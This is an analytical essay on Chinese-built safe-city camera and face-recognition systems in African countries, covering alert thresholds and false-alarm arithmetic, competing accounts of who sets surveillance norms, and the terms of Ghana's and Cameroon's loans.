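# Imported safe-city surveillance systems and who sets AI norms in Africa

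## How a safe-city system works and what counts as a norm

A safe-city system is a package of street cameras, recognition software, police radio and a command centre that companies sell to governments for public security. Vendors also market it as a "smart city" system. African governments have bought such systems since the early 2010s, mostly from Chinese firms and often with Chinese state loans. People disagree about whether the rules that come with the equipment are the supplier's, the buying government's, the legislator's, or ones written into contracts and technical standards that few people see. It is hard to judge between these answers without knowing what the equipment does and where somebody has to choose a setting or draw up a list.

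### Ghana's equipment list

Ghana is a useful example because so much of its paperwork is public. In 2012 the government signed a contract with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, for the first phase of a project called Alpha. That phase put about 800 cameras in Accra, Kumasi, Takoradi and a few border towns, and it gave the country a national command centre, the place from which police and security agencies watch the feeds, as Ghana MPs (2021), a site that covers the country's Parliament, reported. For phase 2 the Ministry of National Security signed with Huawei and the state-owned China Machinery Engineering Corporation. The price was $234,604,266, according to the Parliament of Ghana's *Report of the Committee on Defence and Interior on the commercial agreement*, and China Eximbank, a Chinese state bank, lent most of it. The main items of phase 2 appear in AidData's *China Eximbank provides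 $199.4 million preferential buyer’s credit*, an entry in a database of Chinese lending:

| Item | Quantity | What it does | AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-definition infrared cameras | 8,400 | Film streets by day and night | No |
| Number-plate sites on main roads | 50 | Photograph vehicles and read their plates | Yes, for the reading |
| City network | 600 km | Carries video to the data centres | No |
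| Microwave equipment | 230 | Carries data where there is no cable | No |
| Extensions of the police radio network (eLTE, a private version of 4G) | 240 | Connect officers and remote sites | No |
| Radio terminals | 5,400 portable, 500 in vehicles | Let patrols receive calls, pictures and locations | No |
| Small command centres for security agencies | 26 | Give each agency its own view of the system | No |
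| Data centres | 1 expanded, 1 new backup in Kumasi | Store and process the video | No |
| Video analysis software | No quantity | Condenses footage, flags behaviour, checks a "blacklist" | Yes |

Only two rows involve AI. Ghana paid about $28,000 per camera on the list, far more than a street camera costs, because the price also covers the cables, the radio network and the data centres. Inventories omit some of what governments buy. In CIVICUS's interview *African Governments Are Using “smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* (2026), Wairagala Wakabi, head of the East African digital rights group CIPESA, describes Chinese packages that include training and continuing technical support.

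The row on AI is vague, unlike the rows on hardware. AidData names "behavior analysis" and "blacklist detection" as functions but gives no accuracy figure for either and does not describe the behaviour that should trigger a flag.

### One face and one number plate

When a woman crosses a street in Kumasi under one of the cameras, the camera films her and compresses the video with the H.265 method. Compression matters at this scale because, even compressed to 4 megabits a second per camera (an assumed but ordinary rate), video from 8,400 cameras would fill about 360 terabytes of disk every day. The video then travels by cable or microwave to a data centre. Up to this point, the system is ordinary video equipment of the kind a shopping centre might own.

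Software then searches the frames for faces. When it finds the woman's, a neural network (a program trained on a very large number of photographs) turns the image into a string of numbers. The strings for two photographs should be similar if they show the same person and dissimilar if they don't. According to Roberts (2023), in *Safety and regulating risks*, the network used in Ghana is Huawei's. The system compares the woman's string with that of each person on the watch-list, the set of faces that the police or another agency has chosen to look for, and gives each comparison a similarity score.

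Somebody has to decide how high a score must be before it counts as a match. Grother, who tests face recognition at NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a search with eight candidates. The top two score 3.142 and 2.998, and the lowest scores 0.016. A threshold of 3.0 returns only the top candidate, while a threshold of zero returns all eight for a human reviewer to look through. Live cameras need a threshold because nobody can inspect the closest match for every passer-by. A detective with a single photograph can search without one, but the search will then always return somebody, even when the right person is not in the database.

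If the woman's score clears the threshold, an alert appears in the command centre and an operator compares the street image with the stored photograph. An operator who accepts the match can send a patrol to stop her and check her identity. Vendors and police often present this human check as the safeguard, but it doesn't always work. SE Londoner reported that officers held a Londoner named Thompson for 30 minutes after a wrong match. They demanded fingerprint scans and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents.

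Matching a number plate is simpler than matching a face. A camera at one of the 50 roadside sites photographs a car, and software finds the plate and converts it into text. The system then checks whether the text matches an entry on a list of wanted vehicles, without the graded comparison that a face needs. The typical errors are also easier to understand. The software may misread a dirty plate, or correctly read a copied plate on the wrong car. Each reading can be logged with its time and place, and a year of these entries from main roads shows where a vehicle habitually goes.

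Most people who pass a camera match nobody and trigger no alert, but the system still stores their images. An officer who becomes interested in one of them a month later can take her photograph from an identity card and search the old footage for her. A "video abstraction" function cuts hours of footage down to the minutes in which something happens. According to a specialist cited in ADF Magazine (2026), which the US military publishes, a government that links stored camera data to a population register gets "an accurate map of a person’s movements over time". Driving licences and telephone records can serve the same purpose. Searching stored footage requires no watch-list or alert threshold, so a rule that covered only live alerts would not apply to it. Such searches are limited by how long the footage is kept and who has access to it.

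### How many alerts are right

Most live face-recognition alerts can be wrong even when the software rarely makes mistakes, because very few of the people scanned are on the watch-list. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a city's cameras capture 500,000 faces a day, 50 of which belong to people on the watch-list. The software wrongly flags one in every thousand people who are not on the list, a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and catches 80% of those who are. Each day it produces about 500 false alerts and 40 correct ones, so about 93% of the alerts that reach the operators point at the wrong person.

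The police can move the threshold. Here is the same day with a lower and a higher setting, again with invented rates:

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Share of wanted people caught | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 90% | 5,000 | 45 | 0.9% |
| Middle | 0.1% | 80% | 500 | 40 | 7.4% |
| High | 0.01% | 60% | 50 | 30 | 37.5% |

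At the low setting, an alert comes up every 17 seconds, day and night, and operators are unlikely to check each one carefully. At the high setting, they get one every 18 minutes, but the system misses 20 of the 50 wanted people. NIST describes the same trade-off in iris recognition, where adjusting the decision criteria lowers one kind of error and raises the other. Only better software or better pictures reduce both. Choosing a setting means judging how many innocent people the police may stop for each suspect they find.

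The length of the watch-list matters as much as the threshold, and this is less obvious. Let f be the chance that the software wrongly matches two given strangers at a fixed threshold, and let N be the number of people on the list. NIST gives the relation

false alarm rate = N × f

which holds when the product is small and the software errs equally often on everyone. If f is one in ten million, a list of 10,000 people gives the 0.1% of the example. Let the list grow to 100,000 and the rate becomes 1%, with 5,000 false alerts a day, though nobody has touched the software. An official who adds names to a watch-list therefore raises the odds of a wrongful stop for every passer-by. As for the assumption of equal errors, Roberts argues that false matches fall disproportionately on people with black or brown skin.

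A false alarm rate of 0.1% is pessimistic compared with the best documented police use. London's Metropolitan Police reported a rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. At that rate, the invented day would produce one or two false alerts instead of 500. Eight of the force's ten false alerts concerned Black people, though it called the sample too small to mean much. The force's published log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), also gives details of individual deployments. On 6 January 2026, for example, officers spent six hours on Ilford's High Street with a watch-list of 16,843 people and a threshold of 0.64. The log records about 18,285 faces, 12 alerts, all correct, and seven arrests.

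London's figures shouldn't be applied to Accra or Nairobi, because the London police choose a spot and staff it for a few hours, whereas a safe-city camera is fixed to a pole and has to work with whatever angle and light it gets. A low false alarm rate also doesn't guarantee useful alerts. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at busy London stations and got one alert, which was wrong, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a statement by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. One false alert in 330,000 faces is the same 0.0003% rate, even though the system produced no correct alerts.

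The phrase "false alert rate" can mean different things. SE Londoner uses it for the share of alerts that were wrong, which in London fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 0.0003% figure is a share of all faces scanned. Anyone who quotes a rate to a buying government should have to say which one it is, since the two differ by a factor of well over a thousand. African buyers seldom ask. Roberts, who has since co-edited a study of 11 African countries, found no effort in any of them to measure whether the systems work, ADF Magazine reported.

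### Where governments have bought them

That study, *Smart City Surveillance in Africa*, is the fullest recent survey. The Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research institute, and the African Digital Rights Network published it in March 2026, and it covers Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The 11 governments have spent at least $2 billion, and IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* says this total is certainly too low, partly because surveillance spending is often secret. Ozibo (2026), in *Nigeria leads Africa’s $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment*, reports that the study counted 35,542 cameras, excluding Zimbabwe, which had no figure. Nigeria has 10,000 and Mauritius, a far smaller country, has 4,143. Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries, led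 by ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei, according to Nyabiage, in *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa*. Typically Hikvision provides the cameras, and Huawei or ZTE builds and services the command centre, as Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) explains. South Korean and Russian suppliers each reached three of the 11 countries, and suppliers from the United Arab Emirates reached two. Across the continent, at least 26 countries have a Chinese system that is working, planned or stalled, according to a March 2026 article in the China-Africa Security Radar, which Shinn (2026) summarises in *Chinese Companies Expand Surveillance Projects in Africa*. Jili, in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, counts 16 governments that use Huawei's surveillance technology in their daily work. Plans can far exceed what has been installed. Cameroon began with 70 Huawei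 cameras in 2014 and, by some accounts, hopes for 24,000, as the China Global South Project reported.

### Written rules, technical standards and settled practice

A norm is a shared expectation of what is allowed. With a safe-city system, it can be a written rule, a technical standard or a settled practice. Much of the disagreement about who sets norms in Africa arises because people have different kinds of norm in mind.

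Lawyers look for norms in written rules, such as statutes, regulations, court orders and regulators' decisions. Morocco had a written rule on facial recognition. Its data protection commission, the CNDP, announced a moratorium on the technology for public and private bodies out of concern for privacy and human rights, and called for longer consultations. Anyone could read the moratorium and hold an agency to it.

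A technical standard is an agreed specification of how a product works or how a laboratory tests it. One example is H.265, the video compression method used by Ghana's cameras. Engineers from many countries and companies wrote it through the International Telecommunication Union and its sister bodies, and it came to Ghana as part of a product description on an equipment list. A buyer whose cameras follow an open video standard can more easily replace them with another maker's. But H.265 covers only how pictures are encoded and sets no rules about who may watch them. Specifications for face recognition are more relevant to rights, for instance when a tender sets a maximum error rate.

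Settled practice is what the people who run the system routinely do, whether or not it is written down. In November 2026 Ghana's traffic police confirmed that they had put up cameras under a programme called TRAFFITECH but refused to say how many of them work. A senior officer, Alexander Kwaku Obeng, cited security, according to Ghanamma's *TRAFFITECH Cameras Everywhere, But MTTD Keeps Active Numbers Secret* (2026). An expectation that the public won't be told such things is a norm, and a strong one if nobody contests it. It is doubtful how settled this one is, because five years earlier the minister for national security had given Parliament the same kind of figure for Alpha.

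These forms can diverge because different people produce them, with different aims and at different speeds. Legislators deal with people and purposes, engineers with signals, and officers on shift with whatever is on the screen. An operator can meet every technical standard while breaking the privacy law, and the equipment will not flag the violation.

A contractor can install cameras in 18 months, while a parliament may take years to debate a law. Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* noted that nearly all the countries in the IDS study lack dedicated legislation on public cameras, facial recognition or AI. In most of them, practice has therefore developed for several years without such laws. A written rule can also expire while the technology remains on the market. Morocco's moratorium lapsed, and in August 2022 the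 authorities began tendering for facial recognition at Rabat-Salé airport.

South Africa's state IT agency asked for body-worn police cameras with facial recognition in its tender documents. On 10 September, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *SAPS wants to deploy AI bodycams with facial recognition* that no law governed the function. Five days later, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *Saps bodycam tender collides with Popia's biometrics rules* that, according to the Information Regulator, the country's general data protection act already prohibits it by default. Both reports can be right because South Africa has no law written for police facial recognition, but its general act forbids processing biometric data unless an exception applies. A tender writer who looked only for a dedicated law would therefore have found no prohibition. The software problem is the same for street cameras.

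Safe-city systems may also fall short of their specifications in practice. Alpha's phase 2 list has 8,400 cameras. In 2021 the minister told Parliament that contractors had installed about 6,500 and that a little over 4,000 had power and a connection. In November of that year the vice president, Mahamudu Bawumia, claimed 10,000 since 2017. The Fourth Estate (2021), a Ghanaian investigative outlet, compared his claim with earlier official numbers and rated it "contradictory". Gagliardone (2020) found more widely that the reputation of Chinese surveillance technology for sophistication does not match "its chaotic implementation". A function on an equipment list is therefore weak evidence that anyone uses it, which is a reason for caution about both alarming accounts of these systems and vendors' brochures. The same caution applies to President John Mahama's December 2025 announcement of 60,000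 more cameras and "advanced analytics" for Ghana, reported in Boakye's (2025) *60,000 surveillance cameras to be deployed nationwide*.

Any of these forms of norm could set the alert threshold. A parliament could cap the false alarm rate by statute, or a ministry could write a minimum score into its tender. In London the police set the threshold and publish it in a log, along with the size of the watch-list. AidData's list for Ghana has neither figure. Where no law or contract fixes the threshold, it stays at whatever value the installer or the police unit last set, and nobody outside the command centre can tell what it is.

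## Four answers to who sets the norms

Writers on safe-city systems in Africa disagree about who sets the norms, roughly along four lines. When a command centre still uses the alert threshold its installer set, one observer will call it a Chinese setting because a Chinese firm chose it. Another will call it the government's because the police could change it and haven't. A lawyer will blame parliament for never capping the false alarm rate, and a procurement officer will blame the contract for not mentioning that rate. Several writers on the subject accept much of an answer they reject, which makes the debate hard to follow.

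### The supplier

The view that China exports its way of policing along with its cameras is usually called "digital authoritarianism". China's party-state uses technology to watch citizens, censor them and sideline opponents. On this view, products designed for such a customer spread its assumptions abroad, above all that the police may film everyone, keep the footage and search it without a judge's approval. State loans and subsidies make the products cheap, and the supplier's trainers teach the local police to use them.

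In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, a body that advises the US Congress, the political scientist Feldstein (2020) argued that Chinese exports come with "an authoritarian mindset that implicitly encourages and directly enables repressive uses". Part of the argument is that Chinese companies supply governments that Western companies avoid. Zimbabwe was then under targeted US sanctions, so a Western company that sold its government sensitive digital equipment ran legal and reputational risks, and Chinese companies took the business. The rest of the argument concerns what suppliers' staff do after the sale. Feldstein cited a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. Huawei employees had also encouraged Ugandan security officials to learn from another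 African government by visiting Algiers to study the company's video surveillance there.

Sales material also supports this answer, because vendors use it to tell buyers what a well-run police force should want. *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa* (Gagliardone, 2020) showed that ZTE advertised its systems abroad with results from Yinchuan, a provincial capital in north-west China. In July 2026 Bello Moussa, Huawei's chief solution architect in South Africa, told a government summit in Johannesburg that public safety needs an AI command centre. According to a Huawei press release (2026), he added that such a centre works well only with "data fusion", which means merging separate records from sensors, cameras, networks and databases. European-style data protection law starts from nearly the opposite presumption, that an agency may use personal data only for the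 purpose for which it collected them. An interior ministry that buys software on Moussa's advice therefore also settles whether agencies may reuse personal data for other purposes.

As well as selling technology, Huawei trains officials and policymakers. On 2 November 2026 it opened a programme for them in Lusaka with the Smart Zambia Institute, a government agency. Xinhua's *Huawei launches program to boost Zambia's AI capacity in public services* (2026) lists the national AI strategy among the subjects, alongside technical ones such as prompt engineering. This is evidence that Huawei has access to policymakers, but not that it writes the strategy.

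Feldstein put limits on the argument. Chinese firms face stiff competition from companies in democracies, and he found the evidence on Chinese access to African data inconclusive. In 2020 he called safe-city systems "boutique" techniques because most African governments lacked the trained staff and disciplined forces to control people with them, and found it easier to shut down the internet or arrest journalists. Botswana, Ghana and other democracies mostly bought the equipment to fight crime. If the effect of a camera network depends on how well organised the buyer's security forces are, the buyer must be setting much of the norm.

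In *The Beijing Effect*, the legal scholars Erie and Streinz (2021) go further and dispute the premises. They accept many of the findings about digital authoritarianism but doubt that there is a "China model" to export, because nobody agrees on what it contains and copying it would take a one-party state with China's particular history. They also object to treating undemocratic governments as interchangeable, since a kleptocracy and a quasi-military regime work by different rules. Finally, they reject the picture of a dominant China exporting to passive buyers. Scholars of African politics have been that picture's strongest critics.

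### The buying government

Gagliardone found no Chinese template for the internet in Ethiopia, though Beijing was well placed to apply one there. Between 2000 and 2016 the country received almost half of all Chinese lending for African communications, more than $3 billion, and ZTE and Huawei built its network. But a US National Security Agency operation launched in 2002 first trained Ethiopia's intelligence forces to tap online communications, and the government bought its spyware from European firms. Abiy Ahmed, a former head of the agency responsible for much of the surveillance, later became prime minister and let critics from the diaspora open news outlets. Even if that opening does not last, the same Chinese-built network served a closed policy and then a more open one, which is hard to explain if the network determined either.

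Tekleberhan Woldearegay, who also once ran that agency, gave Feldstein the same account in an interview. He said Americans always suspected secret work with the Chinese, but "We were searching the best technologies from every part of the world." As a former spy chief, he has an obvious interest in saying so, though the purchases from Italy and Germany support his account. Feldstein still thought ZTE's role had let China shape the government's choices.

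According to Gagliardone, Chinese officials and firms have mostly adapted to what African partners asked for, so projects differ considerably between countries. New equipment is also added to existing systems. In South Africa, private camera networks in wealthy neighbourhoods used Australian and Israeli software and disproportionately flagged Black people as potential threats. Hikvision's later contract with a leading South African surveillance company helped enlarge this system but, Gagliardone argues, did not determine how it operates.

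Bulelani Jili, who studies Chinese technology in Africa, asks why officials want the systems. In *Chinese Surveillance Tools in Africa*, Jili (2020) cites Mpho Khunou, the mayor of Rustenburg in South Africa, who hoped that Huawei's products would improve public safety, transport and utilities. Kenya's government was under greater pressure after Al-Shabaab fighters killed dozens of people at Nairobi's Westgate mall in 2013. It needed to show that it was trying to prevent another attack, and cameras were a visible way to do it. In *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*, Jili (2026) lists the usual motives as crime, terrorism, weak police forces, tight budgets and public demand for action. Jili adds that a government may buy a system on permissible grounds and then also use it to monitor protests, so local demand explains why governments buy the systems better than it explains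 how they use them.

Scholars who hold this view know that agency has limits. Jili warned in 2020 that writers romanticise African actors when they presume agency without describing the obstacles to it. In *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, Jili later argued that leaders buy surveillance to strengthen the state but give up some of its sovereignty by handing police functions to Huawei. Jili also argues that when the cameras fail to reduce crime, officials take the failure as a reason to buy more technology. An analysis published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that African governments deal with China, the United States, Europe, the Gulf states, Turkey and Russia at the same time. It calls their agency real but constrained, and concludes that sovereignty depends mostly on "the terms agreed and who sets them".

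Treating "the government" as a single actor is also a problem, because a ministry of the interior, a police chief, a finance minister and a parliamentary committee may want quite different things from a camera contract. People who say that the African buyer decides often mean that the security ministry decides.

### Huawei's and Beijing's version

Huawei also says that the customer is in charge. When activists raised concerns about its systems in Uganda and Ethiopia, the company replied that it only trains customers to use the systems it sells, and neither runs them nor has access to them. It left policies, laws and their enforcement to each country, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei*, a profile of the company. Jili reports that Adam Lane, a public affairs director at Huawei, has blamed any abuse on domestic politics and inadequate African law, and insists that the company is strictly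 separate from the Chinese state. A British parliamentary committee asked the company's security chief, John Suffolk, about Xinjiang, the region where China runs its harshest surveillance. TechCentral quotes him as saying that Huawei's test is "is it legal within the countries in which we operate", and that right and wrong are for others to judge.

The Chinese government takes a similar position. At the 2018 summit with African leaders, Xi Jinping promised five things that China would not do, including interfering in countries' internal affairs and attaching political strings to assistance. In August 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that Chinese technology firms abroad strictly obey local laws, regulations and industry norms. Xinhua's *China refutes U.S. allegations aimed at Chinese tech firms* (2026) reports that Lin, speaking about Latin America and the Caribbean, also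 told Washington to respect countries' right to choose their partners.

This answer is partly right. A manufacturer can't write another country's police law, and few people would want Huawei to try. Chinese officials have also been consistent, and Gagliardone notes that they refrain from presenting China as a model for others. But the companies do the reverse, Gagliardone adds, and their leaflets promise centralised control, less crime and more efficient policing. A vendor who takes credit for lower crime can't easily disclaim all responsibility for how the police achieve it. Lane's strict divide is uncertain too. Erie and Streinz say they have no definitive evidence on how far nominally private firms follow party instructions. They cite reports that Alibaba and Tencent refused some official requests for data, but a lawyer who works on Chinese firms' foreign deals told them that companies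 must align themselves with Xi.

Jili's criticism of the phrase "no strings attached" holds even if Beijing keeps every promise. American and British donors have tied aid and loans to democratic procedures, which has enabled projects that benefit businesses and civil society. Chinese state finance comes without such conditions and goes mainly to governments. Ministries and the police gain capacity, while the courts, newspapers and campaign groups that might check them gain nothing. This tilts the balance somewhat towards the state in a democracy and strengthens the rulers in an authoritarian one. Jili calls the policy "another kind of ideological framework", one that makes China look generous and hides its bias towards state actors. Gagliardone largely agrees, although he sees the loans as a diplomatic tool rather than an attempt to spread a Chinese idea of the internet.

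### Legislators and courts

A different foreign influence, that of the European Union, is visible in written rules. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders. She argues that a large market with capable regulators and strict rules can set the terms for everyone if its consumers won't go elsewhere and companies prefer to sell one product everywhere. Data protection is the standard example. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to Europeans' data wherever a company processes it, with fines of up to 4% of global turnover. Erie and Streinz recount that Facebook first moved its non-European users out of the regulation's reach but later offered compliant settings to users everywhere, though not by default.

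Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, call this change in products de facto and the copying of laws de jure. They describe four ways a legislature may come to copy EU law. It may think the European text is good and suits its own aims. It may encounter the text in international negotiations. Its companies may already comply with the EU's rules, so a similar law would cost them little. Or the EU may reward copying, for instance through trade rules. Paul Schwartz, another law professor, puts less weight on European power and more on a growing international consensus about data protection.

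African states have joined that consensus on paper. By 2020 Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Mauritius, Morocco, Senegal and Tunisia had ratified the Council of Europe's data protection convention, which is open to countries outside Europe. The African Union adopted its own convention on cyber security and personal data at Malabo in 2014, and it came into force in 2023. Texts like these give judges and regulators rules to apply. South Africa's Information Regulator, for example, said that the country's general data protection act already forbids facial recognition on police body cameras by default, and a ruling of that kind binds the police regardless of who made the cameras.

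For police cameras, though, only the half of the Brussels effect in which other countries borrow European law seems likely to work. Siegmann and Anderljung expect little change in products for various government applications, because those markets tend to be regional. They see only a small chance that the EU's planned ban on live facial recognition by police would influence products elsewhere. A Chinese firm that builds a system for an African ministry need not make it fit for sale in Europe. African legislators would have to set the limits themselves, and the texts they borrow usually leave room for security exceptions. Mauritius and Senegal ratified the European convention and also bought Chinese camera systems.

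Campaigners want legislators to set the norms and say they have not yet done so. Wakabi, the head of CIPESA, told CIVICUS that none of the 11 countries in the IDS study, which he co-edited, has a legal framework able to balance security against rights. Governments rolled out the cameras "almost always without clear legal limits or public debate". On this view, the police film everyone because no law stops them, and a supplier that asks only whether a use is legal locally, as Suffolk said Huawei does, will find very little to object to. South Africa, with its general act, is a partial exception. Wakabi's proposed remedies are largely legislative and include restrictions on facial recognition, independent human rights assessments before any new system, and scrutiny by judges and parliaments.

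### Contracts, defaults and standards

In the late 1990s the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig argued that software regulates people much as law does, because it determines what they can do online. Erie and Streinz extend the idea to cables, data centres and cameras, and to the people who build, configure and maintain them. They argue that China influences how other countries govern data mainly by supplying the equipment, and seldom through law. They call this the "Beijing effect".

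Erie and Streinz take the name "Beijing effect" from Bradford but mean something else by it. Bradford thought a Chinese version of the Brussels effect unlikely, and they agree, because foreign companies make a separate product for China instead of following Chinese data rules elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung reach a similar conclusion about AI rules, though they allow that Chinese exports could spread Chinese practices. Erie and Streinz describe three ways Chinese influence spreads. First, governments imitate China's idea of "data sovereignty", meaning state control over data and a preference for keeping them inside the country. Second, Chinese companies help write technical standards, most visibly for 5G mobile networks. Third, Chinese companies build the infrastructure itself, which can spread standards without the involvement of a standards body. When a firm builds products to a certain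 specification and sells them abroad, "the standards embedded in the products get exported as well". Erie and Streinz apply this explicitly to surveillance equipment in smart cities.

This theory depends largely on demand. Governments are drawn to the promise of control over their own data, and Huawei uses that promise to sell its products. At the July summit in Johannesburg, Michael Zhuang, its vice-president for enterprise sales in sub-Saharan Africa, defined "trusted AI" as data localisation, end-to-end security and deep local partnerships, according to Huawei. The head of South Africa's state IT agency said at the same event that the agency had worked with Huawei for many years. The agency advises the government on matters including data sovereignty and standards, and later put facial recognition into its body-camera tender. Its relationship with Huawei doesn't show that Huawei influenced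 the tender.

Erie and Streinz consider data sovereignty an illusion for most developing countries. Keeping servers inside the country determines where the data sit, but control also requires power over the companies that build, run and repair the system, and a poorer state may have little such power. A network supplier may be able to gather information through the network or cut off access. A government can therefore buy Chinese equipment to control its data and end up with less control than it wanted. Jili's paradox about Kenya is similar, though he reaches it from the demand side.

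The same reasoning applies to contracts, because they determine who maintains the system and what leaving it would cost. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that high replacement costs may lock countries in and let Huawei spread its standards. In an interview with CIVICUS, Wakabi makes a similar point about dependence on vendors for maintenance and upgrades, and adds that parliaments rarely learn how a system stores data or who has access to it. Jili's recent work places the most weight on the bundling of finance, vendor, installation, training and maintenance into one offer, which is convenient for the buyer but leaves fewer chances to compare, test or refuse. He argues that Kenya's hurried loan arrangements weakened competition and transparency in this way.

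The evidence for the theory is weaker than the reasoning behind it. Erie and Streinz's fieldwork consisted of interviews in Pakistan between 2017 and 2020, and many of the agreements that would test their claims are secret. Some of their findings fit the theory. Pakistan's long-term plan with China includes adopting a Chinese digital broadcasting standard, and people discovered undisclosed wifi transmitters in the camera cabinets of Lahore's Huawei-built system. Other findings fit less well. In October 2020 Pakistan's telecoms regulator banned TikTok, a Chinese-owned app, and lifted the ban 11 days later, which lawyers there attributed to domestic politics. Erie and Streinz also infer from anecdotal interviews that Chinese firms may emphasise compliance only as far as the host state effectively demands it. If so, an enforced law could still override a factory setting.

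### What to look for

Most of these positions can hold in part at the same time, and a single case rarely decides between them. Uganda's purchase of a Huawei system, for example, looks like Chinese influence to one reader and Ugandan choice to another. The answers come apart where they imply different things about the documents and the record of use. If each were right on its own, one would expect roughly the following:

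| | The supplier | The buying government | Legislators and courts | Contracts, defaults and standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | The lender gains a say in how the police use the system | Officials ask for the loan and choose its purpose | Parliaments and courts amend, delay or stop loans | The loan fixes the vendor, and the vendor fixes the equipment |
| Data clauses | Chinese firms or agencies get access | The buying agency owns and controls the data | Clauses follow national data protection law | Clauses are vague or secret, and whoever maintains the system has access |
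| Uses | Similar everywhere, and close to Chinese policing | Different in each country, following local politics | Narrower where courts or regulators enforce the law | Whatever the software does as installed |
| Law | Statutes move towards China's | Statutes exempt the police where the government wants it | European-style statutes bind the police in practice | Law arrives after the equipment and changes little |
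| Standards | Chinese national standards appear in African tenders | Officials write their own specifications and mix vendors | Statutes or regulators set error limits and require tests | Tenders copy the vendor's specification or standards that vendors helped to write |

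## Whether the loans give the lender a say

A Chinese state bank that pays for a police camera network could influence it by picking the seller, writing conditions on policing into the loan, stopping payments when it disapproved of something, or using the debt years later to extract a favour. The dates, terms and payments of the loans help show which of these happened, and AidData has collected them for several African countries.

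### Ghana's loan, step by step

Ghana financed the second phase of Alpha with a preferential buyer's credit, a low fixed-rate loan from China Eximbank that covers most of a Chinese contractor's price. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $199.4 million preferential buyer’s credit for Phase 2* gives the dates. The Ministry of National Security signed the $234.6 million contract with Huawei and China Machinery Engineering Corporation on 5 December 2018. Ghana's cabinet approved the borrowing on 30 October 2019, and Parliament approved it on 18 November. On 4 December, a year after the contract, the finance ministry signed a loan agreement with Eximbank for $199.4 million, or 85% of the contract price.

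This was a tied loan, meaning Ghana could spend the money only on that contract, so Ghana never had $199 million with which to invite other bids. Eximbank released $170.8 million in ten instalments between June 2020 and June 2022. Ghana had to find the remaining 15% of the price, $35.2 million, elsewhere, and its finance ministry borrowed $35.5 million for the project from Barclays Bank of Ghana. The Barclays loan probably covered Ghana's whole share, since the two sums are so close, in which case the government bought the system almost entirely on credit.

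Eximbank charges Ghana 2.5% interest a year for 20 years. For the first five years, the grace period, Ghana pays interest but no principal. The bank also charges a management fee of 0.8%, about $1.6 million, and a commitment fee of 0.5%. It charges no penalty interest on late payments.

These terms determine Ghana's yearly payments if it repays the principal in equal parts, as Nigeria did with an older Eximbank loan. By the end of 2020, three years into its 13 years of repayments, Nigeria had paid back $92.19 million of $399.5 million, or three-thirteenths, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $399.5 preferential buyer’s credit*. The table applies the same pattern to Ghana, in millions of dollars, and assumes that Ghana drew the whole loan at the start and pays once a year.

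| Year | Principal | Interest | Payment | Value at signing, discounted at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 13.3 | 5.0 | 18.3 | 10.3 |
| 13 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 16.0 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 13.3 | 0.3 | 13.6 | 2.0 |
| All 20 years | 199.4 | 64.8 | 264.2 | 96.9 |

AidData counts 49.7% of this loan as a gift, which looks odd when Ghana has to repay everything it borrowed and $65 million on top. The reasoning is that a dollar paid in 2039 is worth less than a dollar paid now. Suppose that money can earn 10% a year elsewhere. Then $10.3 million invested at signing would grow to $18.3 million by year six, so the payment due that year is worth $10.3 million at signing. All 20 payments together are worth $96.9 million, and Eximbank lends $199.4 million in exchange for them. The grant element is the part of the loan that the payments don't cover:

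grant element = 1 − (96.9 ÷ 199.4) = 51%

With half-yearly payments it comes to about 50%, close to AidData's figure.

The result depends heavily on the 10% reference rate. At 5%, only 23% of the same loan counts as a gift, so the headline figure greatly overstates what a government gained from Eximbank if it could have borrowed elsewhere at 5%.

The price matters too, because Ghana could not use the loan to buy from another seller. Counting its own 15% as cash, Ghana paid the equivalent of $132 million at signing. A buyer who could choose the seller but had to borrow at 10% would have done better only if the same equipment sold for less than $132 million, which is 44% below the contract price. At a reference rate of 5%, a price 20% below the contract would have been enough. CSIS's *China’s Smart Cities in Africa* puts Chinese prices often 30–40% below Western ones, so a Western bidder probably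 could not have offered such a discount, but another Chinese bidder might have. In Zambia, a network of parliamentarians against corruption complained that ZTE's rivals had lower costs, according to AidData's *China Development Bank provides $178.5 million loan for Safe City Project*.

### Cameroon paid much more for its money

Some governments bought Huawei systems with little subsidy. In February 2018 Cameroon's defence ministry borrowed $41.8 million from the Shenzhen branch of the Bank of China for 1,500 Huawei cameras and 2,000 portable radios. AidData's *Bank of China provides $41.78 million loan for Phase 1* gives the interest rate as three percentage points above LIBOR, a benchmark for lending between banks. The rate was about 5.2% at signing and could rise later. In May 2019 the same bank lent another $41.6 million at 6.3%, according to AidData's *Bank of China provides $41.6 million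 loan for Phase 2*.

| | Ghana, 2019 | Cameroon, 2018 | Cameroon, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | China Eximbank | Bank of China | Bank of China |
| Interest rate | 2.5%, fixed | About 5.2%, variable | 6.3% |
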